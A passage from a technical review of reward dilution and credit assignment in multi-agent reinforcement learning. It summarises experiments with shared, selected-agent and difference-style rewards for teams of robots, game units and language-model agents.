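Reducing the number of agents that explore also had less effect on training than on noise. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) considers a layer with n inputs and n outputs. Varying all its weights at random adds noise in proportion to n², while varying only the outputs adds noise in proportion to n. Oripov and colleagues found that gradient estimates improved much faster when neurons explored instead of weights, but with neurons exploring, a network with a million weights reached 80% accuracy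 only about twice as fast.

### What a larger batch averages out

*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 on recognising handwritten digits. The main network had about 80,000 weights, which all learned from one broadcast error.

| Images per update | Updates | Accuracy with one broadcast error | Accuracy with backpropagation |
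| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50,000 | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 92–93% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 450,000 | 97% | 97.5–98% (early in training) |

The improvement doesn't show that a larger batch overcomes dilution, because the weights kept the same random shifts for all the images in each update's batch. A larger batch therefore averaged out differences between images but left the noise from the other weights' shifts unchanged. The networks with larger batches also saw far more images in total.

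To reduce the noise from the other weights, the algorithm has to average over several independent sets of shifts, and each set requires another evaluation of the error. Inoue reports that four sets stabilised a wide network with five hidden layers that had failed to train with one set. This is better evidence that noise from simultaneous exploration was a problem. The deeper networks still did not match backpropagation within the available training time.

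The same distinction applies to teams of robots. If every robot chooses its actions anew for each delivery, a batch of 1,000 deliveries averages out the other robots' exploration. If the robots instead pick an experimental policy each morning and keep it all day, 1,000 deliveries in one day provide only one trial of that combination of policies.

### Where the global reward held up

An early success came in the 1990s, when Robert Crites and Andrew Barto trained four simulated elevators with a shared reward based on passengers' waiting times. The elevators did better than standard dispatching rules, both when they shared a network and when each had its own. With four agents, there is little noise to overcome, and in the sum example, four agents with separate policies need only 12 rounds.

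OpenAI Five, a team of five agents for the video game Dota 2, began training with less reward sharing in order to reduce variance.

The StarCraft battles involve larger teams. In Le and Ta's tests, MAPPO, which learns from the shared reward, did well even with 27 units. Its units normally all use one policy. In the sum example, 27 agents need 104 rounds with separate policies but about eight with a shared one. PPO also averages over large batches, often with thousands of steps, in which the units keep exploring, so even the noise from 26 teammates can largely cancel out before the policy changes.

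A shared policy doesn't necessarily make agents behave alike. *Avalon-M1* also cites a hide-and-seek experiment in which agents with shared parameters and a team reward developed a division of labour. Training the 27 StarCraft units with separate networks and the same total amount of data would show how much their success depends on parameter sharing. If they learned more slowly, the cause could be noise in the global reward or the networks' inability to learn from each other's experience. Repeating the test with a difference reward would show how much of the slowdown was due to noise.

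## Teams of language models trained on a shared reward

Language models can also work in teams. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer may write a program together, or several models may answer the same question and a component called a router picks the answer the user sees. Either way, the team produces one output, which gets one grade. If every model learns from that grade, the grade is a global reward.

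Each action by a language model is a whole text, often hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. COMA's baseline averages over all of an agent's possible actions, which is impossible with texts, and rerunning the team without one agent requires generating and grading new texts. A common alternative, GRPO, samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's grade with the average. This removes the effect of the problem's difficulty, but not the effect of how well an agent's teammates happened to do in a particular attempt.

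### Rewarding only the selected agent

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, by Elai Ben-Gal and Yunjin Tong, examines teams with a router. A simple way to avoid noise from teammates is to reward only the agent whose answer the router selects. Ben-Gal and Tong use a two-agent example to show the problem with this method. In their example, the router selects agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

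| Who is correct | Shared reward (average) | Agent 1's reward if only the selected agent is paid (average) | Agent 1's contribution | Reward that agent 1 takes from agent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Agent 1's contribution is the average grade with both agents minus the average grade with agent 2 alone. This is a difference reward with agent 1 removed in the counterfactual. In every row, rewarding only the selected agent gives agent 1 its contribution plus the reward that agent 2 loses because agent 1 is present. When both are correct, agent 1 adds nothing but still gets 0.8. Agent 1 therefore has an incentive to write answers that the router is likely to select, even if they displace a correct answer from agent 2.

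Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the resulting bias in the gradient comes entirely from the reward an agent takes from its competitors, and that it disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers. In eight small simulated systems, agents rewarded only when selected achieved 85% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 99% under the shared reward. Ben-Gal and Tong predicted that the bias would be detectable in the measured updates of real language models, but the measurements were too noisy to show it.

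### Three sources of gradient noise

The shared reward has no such bias. Subtracting a baseline that ignores the agent's own output doesn't introduce any either, so it can help only by reducing noise. For signals of this kind, Ben-Gal and Tong split the variance of an agent's gradient into three parts:

variance = floor + E[ω(β − B*)²] + E[ωζ²]

Here ω is the squared length of ∇ log π for the agent's text, β is the baseline the designer subtracts, B* is the best baseline that ignores the agent's own output, and ζ is the randomness left in the signal once all the agents have written their answers. The first part is a floor that no choice of baseline can lower. The second part grows as β moves away from B*, and the third is the noise that the router or the designer's estimates add.

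Under the shared reward, β is zero and ζ is the randomness in the router's choice. In the example where only agent 1 is correct, the grade is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the grade has a variance of 0.16 even though the two answers stay the same.

The removal signal, which estimates the agent's contribution, should have a much better baseline. But the grader scores only the selected answer, so the designer has to predict the grades of the others. To make the estimate right on average, the algorithm corrects the prediction for the selected answer and divides this correction by the probability that the router would select that answer. Suppose the router selects one of three agents, the favourite, 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. Without the favourite, it would select each of the other two about half the time. On the rare occasions when the router does select one of them,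 the favourite's signal contains the prediction error multiplied by about 0.5/0.01 = 50.

Ben-Gal and Tong measured this effect with three copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, solving school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each copy had different instructions and its own small set of trainable weights. The table gives the mean squared size of the updates relative to their size under the shared reward, so values below 1 mean less noise.

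| Signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact contribution (needs every answer graded) | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Estimated removal signal | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid signal | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The estimated removal signal was far noisier than the shared reward it was meant to improve on, and it got worse as the router grew more confident. The hybrid signal drops the correction that requires the division. It no longer measures an agent's contribution accurately, but its gradient is still right on average. It predicts whether an answer is correct from the share of the other answers to the same problem that end in the same number. When it used the router's learned predictions instead, the hybrid signal was slightly noisier than the shared reward (1.10).

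The advantage also disappeared when GRPO divided each group of signals by its standard deviation, as it usually does. This scales small signals back up, and the hybrid signal's updates were then 1.92 times as large in mean square as the shared reward's. Nine of Ben-Gal and Tong's eleven predictions about noise held. The two failures were the undetected bias and a technical check on one agent's gradients.

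### Three agents and nine agents

Less noise did not improve training with three agents. After 500 updates in each of seven runs, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.4 with the removal signal and 3.3 with the hybrid signal, and the differences were within the margin of error. All four of Ben-Gal and Tong's predictions about training failed. The hybrid signal was significantly ahead of the removal signal after the first five runs (p = 0.007), but this lead disappeared after two more. In one of those two runs, an agent trained on the hybrid signal fell from 54% accuracy to 22%.

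Ben-Gal and Tong then measured noise in larger teams whose router selected an answer at random. For one of the two roles they tested, the removal signal's noise relative to the shared reward was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. The figures for the other role were almost the same.

A random router dilutes the shared reward differently from the sum example. The grade is always 0 or 1, so its variance can't grow with the team. But the router selects each agent's answer in only 1/N of the rounds, so switching from a wrong answer to a right one raises the average grade by only 1/N. If the teammates are right 60% of the time, the formula T = 16V/g² gives about 31 rounds for three agents and 310 for nine. The number of rounds grows roughly as N², faster than in the sum example.

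The nine-agent training test compared signals within the same team. Three agents stayed untrained. The other six were three identical copies of each of two roles, and each copy of a role learned from a different signal: the shared reward, a reward given only when the copy was selected, or the removal signal. Because the router selected at random, rewarding only the selected agent was unbiased, and the removal signal never divided by less than 1/9. Ben-Gal and Tong trained 21 teams at five learning rates. They counted a copy as collapsed if it ended more than five percentage points below its untrained accuracy.

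| Learning rate | Gain, shared reward | Gain, selected agent only | Gain, removal signal | Collapsed copies (same order) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0, 0 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0, 0 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4, 1 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 | 6, 3 and 3 of 6 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 | 6, 6 and 5 of 6 |

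Ben-Gal and Tong chose their main test, which covered the three lowest learning rates, before collecting any data. The removal signal beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). Its best learning rate was twice that of the shared reward, as expected from the step-size argument for noisy gradients. With each signal at its own best rate, the removal signal gained 5.5 points more, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20 points. The removal signal also beat a reward for the selected agent in 21 of 30 comparisons, but this result was not statistically significant.

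This is direct evidence that noise in a shared reward slows language-model training, because only the signal differed between copies. It is weaker evidence about team size, because the number of agents was not the only thing that changed. The three-agent tests used a router that learned, while the nine-agent tests used a random router and a better way of predicting grades.

The training results also come from one model and one dataset, with a random router that ignores differences between answers that a real router should use. In a separate measurement, with nine agents and a router that favoured answers on which the agents agreed, the noise in the removal signal was still only 0.16 to 0.20 times that of the shared reward, but Ben-Gal and Tong did not train teams with that router.

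### Four copies that learned to cooperate

A plain team reward can still work well in small teams. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026, *s3*) trained teams of four identical language models that could message each other but had no leader or assigned roles. Every agent received the same reward, which was 0 if the team failed and otherwise 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.25 for the text the team generated. A team succeeded if at least one final answer was correct.

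The algorithm ran eight separate teams on each problem and calculated a team-relative advantage for each:

A = (R − average R of the eight teams) / their standard deviation

If two teams earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25. Before the division, the successful teams get +0.75 and the others get −0.25. Every token that a team's members wrote gets the team's value, including tokens from a member who contributed nothing. The method compares teams and does not separate one agent's contribution from another's.

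In the first task, each of four agents received a private number, and at least one agent had to submit the sorted list of all four numbers. With a shared reward, success rose from 2% to 93% after 200 updates. When each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself, success reached 13%, because agents learned to keep their numbers to themselves. Late in this training, agents that never sent a message were correct 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did. Silence lowered the team's chance of success, so the shared reward removed this incentive to free-ride.

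In the second task, the agents searched a maze for an exit that any of them could find alone. Teams succeeded 90% of the time with the shared reward and 91% with individual rewards, which was not a significant difference. Among four agents trained alone, at least one found the exit 80% of the time. Most of the team's skill came from earlier training on scripted demonstrations, which had already brought its success rate to 85%.

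Several features of the training limited dilution. Jha and colleagues used one policy for all four agents. In the sum example, sharing a policy among four agents halves the number of rounds, from 12 to six. The agents in the number task also all had to learn the same habit of announcing their number once and then reading the replies. Each update averaged over 256 teams in the number task and 128 in the maze.

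### Training with four and deploying sixteen

Dilution affects training, so a designer can train a small team and then deploy more copies of the same policy. Jha and colleagues tested this by running policies trained in teams of four with up to 16 agents, without further training. To keep agents from relying on particular teammates, they had given the agents random names and shuffled the list of teammates in every training episode.

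In the number task, agents trained on a shared reward led agents trained on individual rewards by 81 percentage points with four agents, 85 with six, 55 with eight and 18 with twelve. All the policies struggled with 16. The task gets harder as agents are added, because one agent has to collect everyone's number. If each transfer succeeds 90% of the time, a given agent gets every number 73% of the time in a team of four, but 21% of the time in a team of 16. Noise in the reward can't explain the decline, since the agents were no longer learning. In the maze, the team's lead over separately trained agents was about seven points with six agents and disappeared with 16, when nearly every attempt succeeded.

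Starting with a small team can also make the reward more informative. Early in the number task, about half the teams had a member that never sent its number. If agents behaved independently, about 94% of 16-agent teams would have such a member, and successes would be very rare. In the maze, large teams would instead almost always succeed, and an agent affects the result only when all its teammates fail. If each agent independently finds the exit 39% of the time, as single agents did by the end of their training, three teammates all fail in 23% of attempts, while 15 teammates all fail in fewer than 0.1%.

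Jha and colleagues trained every team with four agents, so their experiments don't show how a plain team reward works when training larger teams. They argue that the reward would become noisier because each agent accounts for a smaller share of the outcome, but they did not measure this. They trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, with only one run per condition.

### Agents that work in sequence

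In a team where a planner writes first and a programmer follows, an agent's output changes what later agents do. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, extend the aristocrat utility to this case. For agent k, they subtract the average reward expected after the first k − 1 agents have acted. Averaged over what later agents might do, agent k's credit is

E[R | a₁, …, a_k] − E[R | a₁, …, a_(k−1)]

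This is how much the expected reward changes when agent k's action becomes known, so a planner gets credit for a plan that helps the programmer. Kuba and colleagues used the same quantity to split the advantage of a joint action.

COSAC estimates this credit without extra grades. It models the reward as a sum of one term per agent and fits this model to the rewards in a batch. It then samples alternative continuations from the current policies and scores them with the fitted model. If the reward depends on combinations of actions, the designer can add terms for pairs of agents.

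Deshmukh and colleagues derived that the variance of the shared signal grows in proportion to the number of agents. They tested their method, COSAC, in a simple game with four actions per agent, where they could calculate the exact credits. With 16 agents, COSAC's mean squared error was about a thirtieth of the shared reward's, but the effect on learning was much smaller. The table gives normalised regret, which measures how far the team fell short of the best possible reward during training.

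| Agents | Shared reward | COSAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.119 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 |

The shared reward was only slightly worse with ten agents than with two. A large error in the credit assigned to each action therefore doesn't cause an equally large loss in learning, because training averages over many batches.

All the language-model tests used four agents. On ten science questions, when agents were rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer, the average reward during training was 0.72 with COSAC and 0.66 with the shared reward. When they were rewarded for individual correctness, the final reward was slightly higher with the shared reward, at 0.92 compared with 0.90. In a programming test, COSAC reduced training regret by 61%, but the underlying difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051),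 and one of the ten tasks produced 81% of the gain. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so any benefit was mainly faster learning.

### Rewards spread over long traces

Some commercial systems are much larger than these research teams. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites a report by the Chinese company Moonshot that its Kimi K2.5 system used up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Its successor, K2.6, increased these limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. These are the company's own figures for what the systems can run.

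Zhang describes such a run as an orchestration trace, which records when a lead agent starts sub-agents, what it delegates, which messages and tools they use, and how it combines their results. If every event in the trace receives the same final reward, that reward gives little information about which of thousands of decisions mattered. Zhang calls this "credit diffusion under uniform credit", but presents it as an informal observation and does not establish how fast it grows. Of the 84 works hand-picked for the survey, 23 assign credit or another training signal to individual agents and only two to individual messages.

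A system can have far more sub-agents than learners. According to Jha and colleagues, Moonshot trained K2.5's lead agent while keeping the sub-agents fixed. Variation in the sub-agents' results still adds noise to the lead agent's reward, but no sub-agent has to work out its own contribution to the team's result.

Because language-model agents leave a written record, another model can also read it and judge which agent was responsible. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?*, did this for pairs of agents that improved by revising written instructions rather than the models' weights. Each pair answered each question four times, and a model acting as critic compared the runs. In one case, the second agent wrongly answered "not mentioned" in three of four runs, and the critic traced the error to the first agent's poor search. When Ma and colleagues planted harmful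 instructions, the critic identified all of them, while an earlier method that judged each run separately misjudged two. The critic had only two agents to choose between, however, and with hundreds it would have many more candidates and a much longer record to read.
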